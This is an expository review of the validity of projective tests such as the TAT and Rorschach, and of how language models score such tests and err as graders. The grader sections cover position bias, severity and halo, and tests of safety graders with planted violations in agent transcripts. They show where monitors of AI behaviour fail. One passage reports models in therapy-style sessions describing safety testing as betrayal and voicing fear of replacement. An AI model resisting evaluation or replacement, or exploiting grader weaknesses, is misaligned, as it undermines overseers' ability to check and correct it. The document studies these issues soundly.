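| TAT | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Questionnaire | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The TAT predicted careers better than questionnaires did, as McClelland expected. It also predicted school performance slightly better, though his theory favored questionnaires there. The results therefore support the TAT more than they support the theory. Another prediction had mixed success. TAT scores mattered more when the task itself offered an incentive, such as the right level of difficulty, but social incentives did not affect questionnaire scores as predicted.

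All of these correlations are small. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variance in an outcome. Unreliability may partly explain this. If the reliability of the TAT score is only 0.35, a perfectly reliable version would correlate with the outcome at 0.22/√0.35, or about 0.37. The corrected correlation matters to a theorist who wants to know whether implicit motives exist, but an employer would have to use the actual score. Intelligence could also explain some of the relation, because it correlates with both achievement imagery and income, and Spangler didn't control for it.

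In *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, Woike and McAdams accuse Lilienfeld and colleagues of a slanted review that will make readers dismiss the TAT. They point to four decades of research on the motives for achievement, power and intimacy. For example, people who score high on power are more likely to hold elected office and to get into arguments, and people who score high on intimacy have more friendly conversations in daily life. Woike found that implicit motives were related to which emotional experiences people remembered, while self-reported motives were related to memories of routine events.

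In their reply, Lilienfeld and colleagues stress the size of Spangler's correlations and say that some findings on TAT motives have been hard to replicate. They also point out that their review had already listed the achievement score as empirically supported. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, because Woike and McAdams defend researchers who count motive imagery by written rules, while the review most harshly criticizes clinicians who read the stories and trust their impressions.

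### What the Rorschach adds

In published Rorschach studies, the average correlation with outside criteria is about 0.30 across all kinds of scores. That is good evidence that some scores are valid, but a clinician can't tell from an average which ones.

Defenders have objected to the critics' standards. William Perry argued in 2003 that few other tests have had to meet such strict standards. Garb and colleagues reply that many scales of the MMPI, the standard questionnaire for mental disorders, meet them, and so does Loevinger's sentence-completion test, which is itself projective. They also complain that Hibbard's full-length critique of the 2000 review does not discuss the validity of individual Rorschach scores.

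Meyer and several co-authors argued in 2001 that studies of single scores may underestimate what a skilled clinician can do, because clinicians combine a score with a person's history, behaviour and other test results. They thought it "virtually impossible" to test such individual judgements in large samples.

Researchers can, however, test whether clinicians become more accurate when the Rorschach is added to the information they already have, which is called its incremental validity. This matters in practice because a Rorschach takes two to three hours to give, score and interpret. In the studies that Lilienfeld and colleagues review, adding it almost never made psychologists' judgements more accurate, and in several studies accuracy fell. Many of these studies may have used older scoring systems, so they are weaker evidence about Exner's system. The TAT did no better. In one study, psychologists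 distinguishing psychiatric patients from nurses were right 88% of the time with the MMPI alone and 80% with the MMPI and the TAT.

Statistical formulas make better use of the Rorschach than clinicians do. The Schizophrenia Index improved predictions of psychotic conditions beyond those from the MMPI alone, though independent researchers had not replicated this by 2000. For depression, adding Exner's Depression Index to the MMPI raised the correlation with diagnosis only from 0.33 to 0.35. A developer could similarly test whether a grader's score for "misaligned goals" predicts anything that a plain count of forbidden actions doesn't.

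The most thorough defence came in 2013, when Joni Mihura, Meyer and two colleagues published *The Validity of Individual Rorschach Variables*, which examined each of the 65 main variables in Exner's system. The average correlation was 0.27 with outside criteria such as diagnoses and observers' ratings, and 0.08 with people's own reports, which was similar to Spangler's figure for the TAT. Thirteen variables, mostly concerning perception and thinking, had excellent support. Another 13 had little or none, and 12 had no relevant studies.

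In 2015, Wood, Garb, Lilienfeld and two co-authors accepted the analysis as a fair summary of the published research and withdrew their earlier call for a moratorium on using the test. But they suspected publication bias, so they reanalysed four variables with unpublished dissertations included, and got lower correlations. Mihura and her colleagues replied that the reanalysis contained errors and omitted studies, and that many of the dissertations were poor. They also noted that the critics reported no evidence of agreement between scorers for their own coding of the studies, although they had long demanded such evidence. The two sides still disagree about emotional and personality scores, but both now accept the main scores for disordered thinking.

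### Which indexes survived

The indexes that met the three requirements in 2000 were a small fraction of those in use.

| Index | Supported use | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Rorschach: strange wording and poor fit to the blot, including the Schizophrenia Index | Schizophrenia and borderline personality disorder | Exner's norms gave too many false alarms |
| Rorschach: Thought Disorder Index | Disordered thinking | Researchers usually score it from tape recordings |
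| Rorschach: Prognostic Rating Scale | Outcome of treatment | Many of the studies were poor |
| Rorschach: Oral Dependency Scale | Dependent behaviour | No current norms |
| TAT: need for achievement | Achievement in life | Small correlations, possible overlap with intelligence |
| TAT: Social Cognition and Object Relations Scale, on how people picture others | Borderline personality disorder; one subscale for a history of sexual abuse | Few studies, and the cards vary |
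| Figure drawings: overall quality | Telling disturbed from normal people | Overlap with intelligence and artistic skill |
| Loevinger's sentence-completion test | Ego development | Few clinicians use it |

Garb and colleagues later added a set of Rorschach signs of brain damage and two scales for hostility and anxiety. Most traditional interpretations failed. Reviews found no well-established relation between movement answers and intelligence, or between answers that use black or grey and depression. Independent researchers usually found no relation between the Depression Index and diagnoses of depression. No single feature of figure drawings passed.

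The best-supported Rorschach scores require the least inference. People with schizophrenia often speak strangely and misperceive things. When they do so while describing an inkblot, the scorer directly observes symptoms that a psychiatrist would listen for in an interview. Inferring depression from a response like "a grey bat" also requires a theory that links grey to depression.

Scores that depend on a longer inference can also work if they are well constructed. Both the achievement score and Loevinger's test add up many responses, which averages out some of the error in each, and both use pictures or sentence beginnings chosen to bring out the trait. Loevinger also revised the scoring rules repeatedly, trying each version on new samples and changing even the definitions of the stages when the data didn't fit.

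Even an index supported by research may not be usable for an individual. The subscale for a history of sexual abuse measures how benevolent the relationships in a child's stories are, and abused children are expected to score lower. In two independent studies they did, averaging 2.71 against 3.32 for non-abused children in one and 2.48 against 2.64 in the other. But the abused children in the first study scored higher on average than the non-abused children in the second, so a clinician couldn't tell whether one child's score indicated abuse.

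## How well do language models score projective tests?

Researchers have scored projective tests with two kinds of language model. A trained classifier is a fairly small model that learns to score from thousands of texts people have already coded, without being given the scoring manual. A prompted model is a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, that receives the scoring rules in its prompt. Safety graders are usually prompted models, but the best evidence on projective tests concerns trained classifiers.

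### Coding stories for motives

In *Automatic Implicit Motive Codings Are at Least as Accurate as Humans’*, Nilsson, Runge and colleagues (2025) used 85,028 sentences to train classifiers to code Picture Story Exercise stories for achievement, power and affiliation. They started from RoBERTa, an older language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. For each motive, a classifier uses those numbers to estimate the probability that the sentence expresses that motive. They then added up each person's probabilities and corrected for story length.

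The classifiers were tested on stories from 551 people, which had been kept out of training. The results were compared with the average agreement between human coders in earlier papers.

| Motive | Correlation between classifier and coders | Published ICC | ICC between human coders elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Power | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Affiliation | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

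The published ICCs are higher than the human ones, but they are probably too high for this comparison. They seem to describe the average of the classifier's score and the coder's score, while the human benchmark is for one coder. For every motive, the published ICC exceeds the ordinary correlation between the classifier and the coder, which is possible for the average of two raters but not for a single rater. The Spearman-Brown formula converts a correlation of 0.78 to 2 × 0.78 / 1.78, or 0.88, for the average of two raters, and all three published values are within about 0.01 of what this formula gives.

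The correlations are the fairer comparison, and by that measure the classifiers do about as well as a second human coder. A later version, in which the researchers also adjusted RoBERTa itself, reached 0.80, 0.83 and 0.86. The claim in the title is therefore fairly well supported, although the human figures come from different stories.

The correlations behind these averages varied widely between pictures. According to *Supplemental Material for Automatic Implicit Motives Codings*, the correlation for achievement was 0.77 on a picture of applause but 0.32 on one of a couple by a river. Few people are likely to write about achievement when they see the couple, so the low correlation may be another case of the rare-label problem. The classifiers could also rank people well while giving them the wrong totals. On stories by 30 people from a 2004 study, the consistency ICC for power was 0.70,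 but the absolute-agreement ICC was 0.43.

Nilsson and colleagues also asked three new coders to recode sentences on which the classifiers and the original coders strongly disagreed. The new coders agreed with the classifiers in 85% of cases. A classifier can code more accurately than the people it learned from because human coders' errors are partly random. If a tired coder misses an achievement image in one story, the classifier is still trained on hundreds of similar images that coders marked correctly.

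The 85% applies only to strong disagreements, where the classifier was confident, so it doesn't show who was right in closer cases. Nobody recoded sentences to look for mistakes that the classifiers and the original coders shared. The classifiers could also be confident when people were divided. Two of the three new coders marked the sentence about Kennedy's "oratorical duel" for power, but the power classifier gave it a probability of 1%.

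### Why the arousal experiments matter more

A classifier trained on human coders' scores also learns the mistakes they share, so its agreement with the coders can't show that the codes reflect motives. Nilsson and colleagues therefore also used their classifiers to score stories from two classic experiments on motive arousal. In such experiments, researchers try to strengthen a motive in some participants, for example by presenting a task as a test of ability, and compare their stories with a control group's. The classifiers' scores reproduced the original results.

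A classifier's ability to separate the two groups is stronger evidence than its agreement with coders, because the experimenter decides which group should score higher without relying on any coder's opinion. If coders and classifiers both tended to mark long sentences for achievement, they would agree with one another, but this shared habit would not normally separate the groups.

The test is still easier to pass than it sounds, because motive researchers developed their coding rules from arousal experiments, by looking for imagery that became more common when they aroused a motive. A classifier that has learned the rules should therefore reproduce such results. The experiments also can't show that a score captures lasting differences between people, since they only change a motive for a short time. And someone who has just taken a supposed test of ability may write about tests simply because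 tests are on their mind.

### Three classifiers on the same sentences

Two other groups have built classifiers for the same motives. Brede and colleagues introduced the Automated Motive Coder in *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises*. They report that it is about as accurate as expert coders in several languages, and they found the usual gender difference in affiliation. That difference is weaker evidence than an arousal experiment, because men's and women's stories may differ in many ways unrelated to the motive. Pang, Ring and Huang (2026) trained their classifier, which uses the language model ELECTRA, on more than 350,000 coded English sentences, most of them from individual motive researchers.

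*Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (Ring, 2026) tested all three classifiers on 1,358 sentences from the manual that human coders train with. Each sentence has a yes/no code for each of the three motives, and about 12% of the codes are "yes".

| Classifier | Correlation with the manual: power, achievement, affiliation | Share of the manual's "yes" codes missed | Share of its own "yes" codes that were wrong |
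|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 0.78, 0.86, 0.77 | 21% | 15% |
| Nilsson and colleagues | 0.65, 0.60, 0.71 | 24% | 34% |
| Automated Motive Coder | 0.61, 0.59, 0.64 | 36% | 32% |

Percent agreement ranged from 92% to 96%, which would have made all three look excellent, but a program that never marked any motive would have reached 88%.

Ring would expect a classifier to meet about the same standard as trainee coders, an agreement of 0.85. Only one of the nine correlations reaches 0.85, though the comparison is rough because the human standard is not a correlation. Ring also helped to build the classifier that did best. Its larger and more varied training set plausibly explains this, but a comparison by an outside group would be more convincing.

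These figures are for single sentences, so they look worse than Nilsson and colleagues' person-level results, where some errors cancel out. On single sentences from their own held-out stories, the correlations were 0.67 for power, 0.70 for achievement and 0.74 for affiliation. The drop on the manual's sentences was therefore small for power and affiliation but substantial for achievement.

The newest classifier in *Motivational Computing* (Ring, 2026) makes most of its mistakes on sentences with idioms, metaphors or implied motives, where a coder has to infer the most. Ring advises researchers to keep checking the classifier's scores by hand, especially on kinds of text not in the training data.

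### Giving a general model the manual

In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) tested how prompted models score TAT stories. The models used a version of the Social Cognition and Object Relations Scale, which rates eight aspects of a story from 1 to 7, such as the complexity of its characters and how it handles aggression. The scale's guidelines include 92 stories with the average ratings of two to eight trained people. The researchers dropped two stories that some models declined to rate.

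The four best graders were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Their ratings had Spearman (rank-order) correlations of 0.60 to 0.68 with the experts' ratings and differed from them by about 0.6 points on average. When a grader rated the same stories again, its two sets of ratings correlated at 0.81 to 0.89.

Each grader's ratings were therefore much more consistent with each other than with the experts' ratings. Dzega and colleagues call the graders' ratings highly consistent with those of human experts, which is generous for correlations in the 0.60s. The figures are also slightly inflated because the researchers picked the four graders that did best on these same stories.

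Disagreement among the experts may explain part of the gap. The guidelines only required raters to have an ICC above 0.60. If the experts' average ratings had a reliability of exactly 0.60, even a perfect grader could not correlate with them above √0.60, or about 0.77. Their actual reliability was probably higher, in which case the graders' errors would explain more of the gap.

The source of the text can matter a lot when models score sentence completions. For *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026) wrote a 20-item test based on Robert Kegan's theory of adult development, which describes stages in how people make sense of their experience. They first had Gemini 3.1 Pro complete the sentences six times for each of 23 profiles of imaginary people at known stages. Twelve models then tried to identify the stage.

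Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and Gemini itself identified the intended stage every time. Two human raters read 46 of the 138 sets of completions. Their consensus matched the intended stage only 65% of the time, but was never off by more than half a stage.

The researchers then gave the test to 83 real people. Claude and Gemini now each reached only "fair" agreement with the human raters, with many near misses. The human raters also agreed poorly with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.31. The raters had only a basic introduction to Kegan's theory and a brief guide, so their scores were a weak standard for judging the models.

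Still, the perfect scores on the imaginary people are suspicious. The models have probably learned similar ideas of how a person at each stage talks, so one model writes the stereotype and another recognises it. Gemini recognising its own writing can't be the whole explanation, because Claude and Grok did equally well. Similarly, the graphologists and untrained people agreed about handwriting because they shared the same associations. A developer who tests a deception grader only on transcripts that a model wrote on request could get the same misleadingly good result.

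There is much less evidence on the Rorschach. Csigó and Cserey (2026), in *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, gave the ten cards to GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and used Exner's system to code the answers by hand. They then asked Claude 3.7 to count and summarise the same features. It counted Grok's ten answers correctly, miscounted GPT-4o's fifteen and gave no total for Gemini's twenty. It also made mistakes with determinants and missed some of the human themes. The study tested only one older model as a scorer, the task was loosely specified, and the researchers did not measure how well they agreed with each other in their own coding, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the full manual.

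### When a model takes the test

When a language model takes a projective test, researchers can claim that the grader applied the scoring manual correctly or that the score measures a trait of the model. Comparing the scores with expert ratings tests only the first claim. To support the second, researchers would have to show, for instance, that models with high aggression scores act more aggressively outside the test, or that training a model to be more aggressive raises its score.

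Dzega and colleagues had 15 models write 63 TAT stories each, and the four graders scored the stories. Most models scored highly for understanding social situations and portraying complex characters. They scored lowest, at about 5 out of 7, for self-esteem, moral concerns and handling aggression. Dzega and colleagues conclude that the models "consistently fail to perceive and regulate aggression".

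That conclusion goes well beyond the scores. A model may understand aggression but avoid writing about it because of its safety training, and the researchers concede that they can't distinguish this from a failure to understand it. The scoring rules alone may also produce lower scores. In a similar study, described below, the grader is instructed to give a 4 when a story contains no evidence on a dimension. If the graders here did something similar, a score near 5 could mean that the stories contained little aggression. The researchers did not read the stories to check.

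The four graders were also among the 15 models tested, so they may have favoured their own stories. GPT-5 got the highest overall score, 6.7, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the newer Claude Sonnet 4. But two of the graders, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 5.8 and 5.6, so favouritism can't fully explain the results. Larger and newer models generally scored higher, which may only mean that they write richer stories. On this scale, people's scores for social understanding and complex characters also correlate with intelligence.

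The scores do show that models differ in the stories they write, but Csigó and Cserey's transcripts illustrate why it's hard to infer a trait from those differences. Grok compared one inkblot to art projects "we did in school", an experience it never had. Grok and Gemini had given usable answers only after the researchers asked them to respond as a human test-taker. Such an answer shows something about how the model plays a human, so Csigó and Cserey warn against reading it as evidence of an "inner world". Xiao and colleagues similarly treat a stage as a property of the response, not of whoever wrote it.

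### Recovering a trait that the researchers assigned

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, told models to play characters with assigned traits, so that the correct traits were known. They gave these models projective tests and checked whether graders could recover each character's traits. Gemini had recognised a classic TAT card and named its number, so the researchers generated new pictures and inkblots. One model scored the answers and then used those scores to make a diagnosis. The researchers tried three small models in this role.

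The depression test used 15 patient profiles with four levels of severity. The three graders identified the right level for 3, 6 and 6 of the 15. For suicidal thoughts, they got 6, 4 and 1 right. Picking levels at random would get about 4 right. A standard questionnaire did no better, with 2 and 3 correct. The questionnaires beat all three graders on personality.

Wang and colleagues see the main advantage of projective tests as resistance to consistent bias from the test setting. When they told the characters that they were in a job interview or a confidential counselling session, the questionnaire answers about suicide shifted towards looking healthy, while the projective scores showed no such consistent shift. However, the projective scores had almost no stability. Kappa between the neutral and reframed versions ranged from −0.42 to 0.05 for depression and suicide risk, compared with 0.67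 to 0.79 for the questionnaires. Random scores would also be free of consistent bias, and under the paper's own scheme, low agreement with no clear direction counts as noise. The researchers attribute the low kappas to the small number of profiles, but 15 profiles would then also be too few to establish the advantage.

Larger graders might do better, but success would show only that the test can recover a role described in the model's instructions, not what the same model is like without the role.

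### Therapy sessions with a blind coder

*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for something stable in the models themselves. The researchers treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients and asked open questions about their early days, fears and failures. The answers described training as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as betrayal. The researchers then ran 525 sessions to find out what these stories depended on, and coded the answers for eleven themes, including shame, fear of replacement, and limits or constraints.

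The coder did not see which experimental condition an answer came from, but could have inferred it from some answers. In one condition, for example, the models had to call themselves "the model". The coder also had to attach a quotation from the answer to every theme marked as present, so readers can check each positive code against the text. They can't use the quotations to find themes the coder missed, though, and the paper does not report any measure of agreement between independent coders.

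Starting a new conversation for every question barely changed how many themes appeared, so the models weren't just elaborating on their earlier answers. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", by which they mean a pattern in the output, not a feeling.

The emotional part of the pattern was unstable. At the end of 100 sessions, the researchers gave the models the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. The average was 13.1 after sessions with a warm therapist, which would count as moderate anxiety in a person, and 0.04 after a neutral interview. The models recognised the questionnaire in every session, so recognition can't explain the difference. If the score measured how anxious a model is, it shouldn't change this much with the interviewer's manner.

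The themes that persisted were mostly about training, evaluation and constraints. When the interviewer discouraged claims about feelings, emotional themes fell from 1.78 to 0.27 per answer, while these more technical themes rose from 1.99 to 2.74. Some of the questions invite such answers. The question that produced the most themes was about how the model relates to the people who evaluate or rely on it. Developers do train, evaluate and constrain these models, so a model that mentions this when asked about itself may only be answering accurately.

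## What errors do language-model graders make as raters?

Language-model graders can make some of the same errors as teachers who mark essays. A teacher may mark every essay harshly, which educational researchers call severity, or give high marks for grammar because she liked a lively opening, which they call halo. Language-model graders can also make errors that few teachers make, such as reversing a verdict because two answers were presented in the opposite order.

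These errors need different remedies, and it is rarely possible to tell from an agreement coefficient which of them a grader is making. Researchers have mostly measured them on essays, summaries and chatbot answers. Safety graders are the same kind of model doing a similar task, so they probably make the same errors, though the errors may be larger or smaller.

### Different verdicts on the same text

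A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model chooses the most probable word every time. At higher settings, a grader can grade the same text twice and return different verdicts.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three graders three times each with identical prompts and settings. One task was to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source article. Krippendorff's alpha between a grader's own runs on this task was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When the task was to choose the better of two chatbot conversations, the alphas fell to between 0.27 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent grader, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the pairs.

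Turning off the randomness makes a grader give the same verdict each time, but that verdict can still be wrong. On the summaries, Qwen 3 was 79.4% accurate in an average run, 79.2% with the randomness turned off, and 80.6% by majority vote over three runs. The other two graders gained a little over 2 points from the majority vote. Random inconsistency therefore reduced these graders' accuracy less than you might expect from their low alphas.

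A much larger study found the same contrast between stability and accuracy. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve graders score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English school essays. Each grader scored each of its essays at least three times. For nine of the twelve, a single score was enough to estimate the grader's own average with a reliability of 0.80, and the other three needed two scores. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best grader's errors were larger than the typical difference between two trained human markers.

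The arithmetic explains why repetition can't close this gap. For a given text, averaging k scores from the same grader gives

expected squared error = bias² + random variance / k

Making more calls per essay shrinks only the second term. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays an average of 189 points below the human scores, and averaging a thousand calls per essay would not remove that gap.

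### The order of two answers

Many graders compare two answers and pick the better one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such graders and collected about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature 0. Their benchmarks included MT-Bench, which contains pairs of chatbot answers that people have already compared, and JudgeBench, which contains harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The researchers repeated each judgment several times and swapped the order of the answers.

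| Grader | Agreement with itself, MT-Bench (alpha) | Verdicts changed by the swap, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by the swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

On MT-Bench, the grader that agreed with itself most was also the one most affected by swapping the order of the answers. This is possible because a grader that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly.

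Norman and colleagues also report a position-bias score, defined as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%. The score was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These scores are hard to reconcile with the table. If Qwen always picked a winner and every changed verdict favoured the first answer, a change rate of 18.9% would give the first answer about 59% of the wins, a bias of 0.09. The researchers may have counted ties in a way that raises the score. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret, and it is high enough to be a problem.

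Evaluators can deal with position bias by grading every pair in both orders. It doesn't arise when a safety grader scores one transcript at a time.

The same study found almost no bias towards longer answers. For all 21 graders, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. That is suspiciously small, because with 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 in graders with no length bias. Showing each pair in both orders may have cancelled the effect in the calculation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested length more directly by adding harmless padding to answers from a deliberately tricky benchmark. Its bias measure was 0.55 for the smallest grader and about 0.13 for the strongest ones. Length bias has probably declined in newer graders, but evaluators shouldn't assume it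 is gone.

Norman and colleagues make another claim that needs care. On MT-Bench, every grader's percentage agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa, which they attribute to chance agreement. They take chance agreement to be about one third, since there are three possible verdicts (first, second or tie). At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48.

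Ties probably account for the rest. The percentage leaves out pairs that people judged to be ties, while kappa seems to include them. If so, a kappa of 0.48 means that the grader matched people on about 65% of all pairs, and about 20 points of the 37-point gap come from comparing different sets of pairs. On RewardBench, a third benchmark, where every pair has a winner, the average gap was only about 10 points. Much of the trouble on MT-Bench therefore seems to be that graders and people disagree about when two answers are equally good.

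### Stress tests

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has published a free tool that evaluators can use to check a grader for errors like these before relying on it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool alters responses and checks whether the grader's verdict changes only when it should.

| Test | What the tool does | What a good grader does |
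|---|---|---|
| Label flip | Rewrites a response so that the correct verdict is reversed | Changes its verdict |
| Layout | Adds blank lines, spaces or indentation | Keeps its verdict |
| Paraphrase | Changes the wording but not the meaning | Keeps its verdict |
| Length | Expands or shortens the response without changing its content | Keeps its verdict |
| Repetition | Submits exact copies | Keeps its verdict |
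| Score levels | Writes new responses that deserve each score on the scale | Gives the intended score |
| Agent transcripts | Edits the record of a multi-step task so that it breaks or satisfies the rubric | Follows the edit |

Dev and colleagues used the tool to test GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and a Claude model. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about threats to national security and public safety, the graders gave the correct verdict on 83% of exact copies but on only 50% of the label flips. In transcripts of agents carrying out harmful tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 planted violations, and the others caught 14 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake more often, wrongly failing 4 of 16 corrected transcripts.

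The paper offers thin evidence for its conclusion that layout changes do more damage than paraphrases. The tool counts how often a verdict matches the correct label, not how often it changes, so scores after layout changes should be compared with scores on exact copies. On HarmBench, another safety benchmark, the graders averaged 68% on exact copies and 50% to 62% after layout changes, which looks like a drop. On school essays, they averaged 38% on exact copies and 35% to 53% after layout changes, so there was no clear drop. Most of the tests used about ten responses, so a single verdict could move a grader's score by about 10 points. The tool is more useful than these first results, because evaluators can run it on their own graders with more responses.

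### Severity

In Sunkavalli's study, the most lenient grader, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the Brazilian essays an average of 30 points above the human scores on a 1,000-point scale. The harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. Yet the two graders' correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53. The correlations for all twelve graders fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a grader by its correlation would not show how severe it is.

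Trained people differ much less. On the English essays, the two human markers' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient graders were 15% to 33% apart. Eleven graders will naturally have a wider range than two people, but Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which allow for this, and the graders' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much. (The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from practice websites that don't identify their markers. The distance between graders is therefore firmer evidence than any grader's distance from the human scores.)

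Severity matters most when a score has to clear a threshold. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then corrected the model's scores by its average error on 100 essays with human marks. This reduced wrongful failures to 10% of all essays but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%.

A single correction works badly when a grader's severity depends on the quality of the text. On average, the graders scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some whose markers were unusually generous, and almost any second rater will score those lower. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human's marks and compared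 the graders with the other's. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in a third and reversed in the fourth, so an evaluator would have to check for it on each new task.

Sunkavalli also tested, as planned, whether severity misleads people who are choosing between graders. Correcting for severity reordered several graders on a table of agreement with humans, but the largest change was 0.029, and chance alone could produce changes of up to 0.107. The test could have missed small effects, but it suggests that severity distorts the level of the scores much more than the choice of grader.

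### Separating severity from quality

A low score can come from a poor text or a harsh grader. Many-facet Rasch models, which exam boards have long used for human markers, estimate the two separately. For two neighbouring scores, c and c + 1, the model says that

log(probability of c + 1 / probability of c) = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for c + 1

Suppose a text has a quality of 1 and the last two terms are 0. A lenient grader with a severity of −0.5 will choose the higher of the two scores 82% of the time, and a harsh grader with a severity of 1.5 only 38% of the time. The statistical model can separate severity from quality only because the graders score the same texts. If one grader scored only the first language model's transcripts and another scored only the second's, we couldn't tell whether low scores came from a harsh grader or a badly behaved model.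 The basic version also assumes that a grader is equally harsh on every text, which was often false in Sunkavalli's data.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to the ratings of 17 small language-model graders and another to those of eight people, all of whom had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The two models' estimates of a summary's quality correlated 0.37. The researchers also measured how far the ratings of each summary strayed from each model's predictions, as a sign of how hard the summary was to judge, and these measurements correlated only 0.15.

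When Cong and colleagues used only the larger graders and the three expert humans, the rank-order correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for difficulty. Graders found it harder than people did to judge whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, and easier to judge whether it was coherent. Agreement among graders is therefore poor evidence that people would find a text easy to judge.

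Graded response models approach the problem from the grader's instructions. In these models,

probability of a score of at least k = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (quality − bₖ)))

Here, *a* is how sharply scores respond to quality, and *b*ₖ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or more. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven graders four versions of the same instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each version gets its own *a* and *b*, but each text's quality stays the same. If *b* rises when the instructions contain typos, the typos have made the grader harsher.

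The researchers wanted a measure of scoring precision to vary by less than 10% between versions, and reliability to be above 0.7. No grader met both standards on all 20 criteria. GPT-4o met both on six, and no grader met both on any of the six criteria for images. More detailed instructions often helped. When GPT-4o judged how natural a dialogue sounded, they reduced the variation from 28% to 10%, and to 1% when they also asked for step-by-step reasoning. For Llama 4 Scout, however, detailed instructions alone raised the variation from 33% to 44%.

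Choi and colleagues fit the model to one grader at a time, so "quality" means quality as that grader scores it. If a grader marks down blunt answers under all four versions of the instructions, the model will give those answers lower quality estimates. Detecting this bias requires comparing the grader with other raters.

The UK AI Security Institute has proposed a more flexible method based on ordinary regression. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) treat each score as the sum of a baseline, an effect for the grader and an effect for the tested model. Cut points turn this sum into a score from 1 to 10. An evaluator can add further terms, such as one for response length, and study the grader and the tested models in one analysis.

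The method can also explain why agreement is low. In one of the paper's examples, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero. The regression showed that this was because the human raters gave consistently higher scores than the graders, and alpha rose substantially once the researchers removed each rater's average tendency. An evaluator could fix that disagreement by recalibrating the graders, whereas random disagreement would require a better rubric or a better grader. All the data in the paper are simulated, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence of how biased real graders are.

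### Halo

Sub-scores for the same essay usually correlate because good writers tend to be good at several things. To measure halo, the effect of one overall impression on several sub-scores, researchers first have to remove this real correlation. Sunkavalli used a Rasch model to predict each sub-score, then examined the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If a grader tends to score the same essays higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, those differences correlate, which suggests halo.

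This correlation averaged 0.26 for the graders on the Brazilian essays, compared with about 0.15 for trained people marking the English essays. The graders therefore narrowly met the rule Sunkavalli had set in advance for having more halo than people. But the two groups had marked different essays in different languages, using different rubrics. When Sunkavalli had the graders mark the English essays on the same traits as the humans, the graders had less halo than the humans.

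| English essay set | Graders (median) | First human marker | Second human marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The human figures are also much higher than in the first comparison, where they ranged from 0.00 to 0.26. The marks were the same, but Sunkavalli had fitted the model to humans and graders together instead of to humans alone. Because this change alone moved the figures so much, the measure can't show whether humans or graders have more halo, and Sunkavalli treats the question as open.

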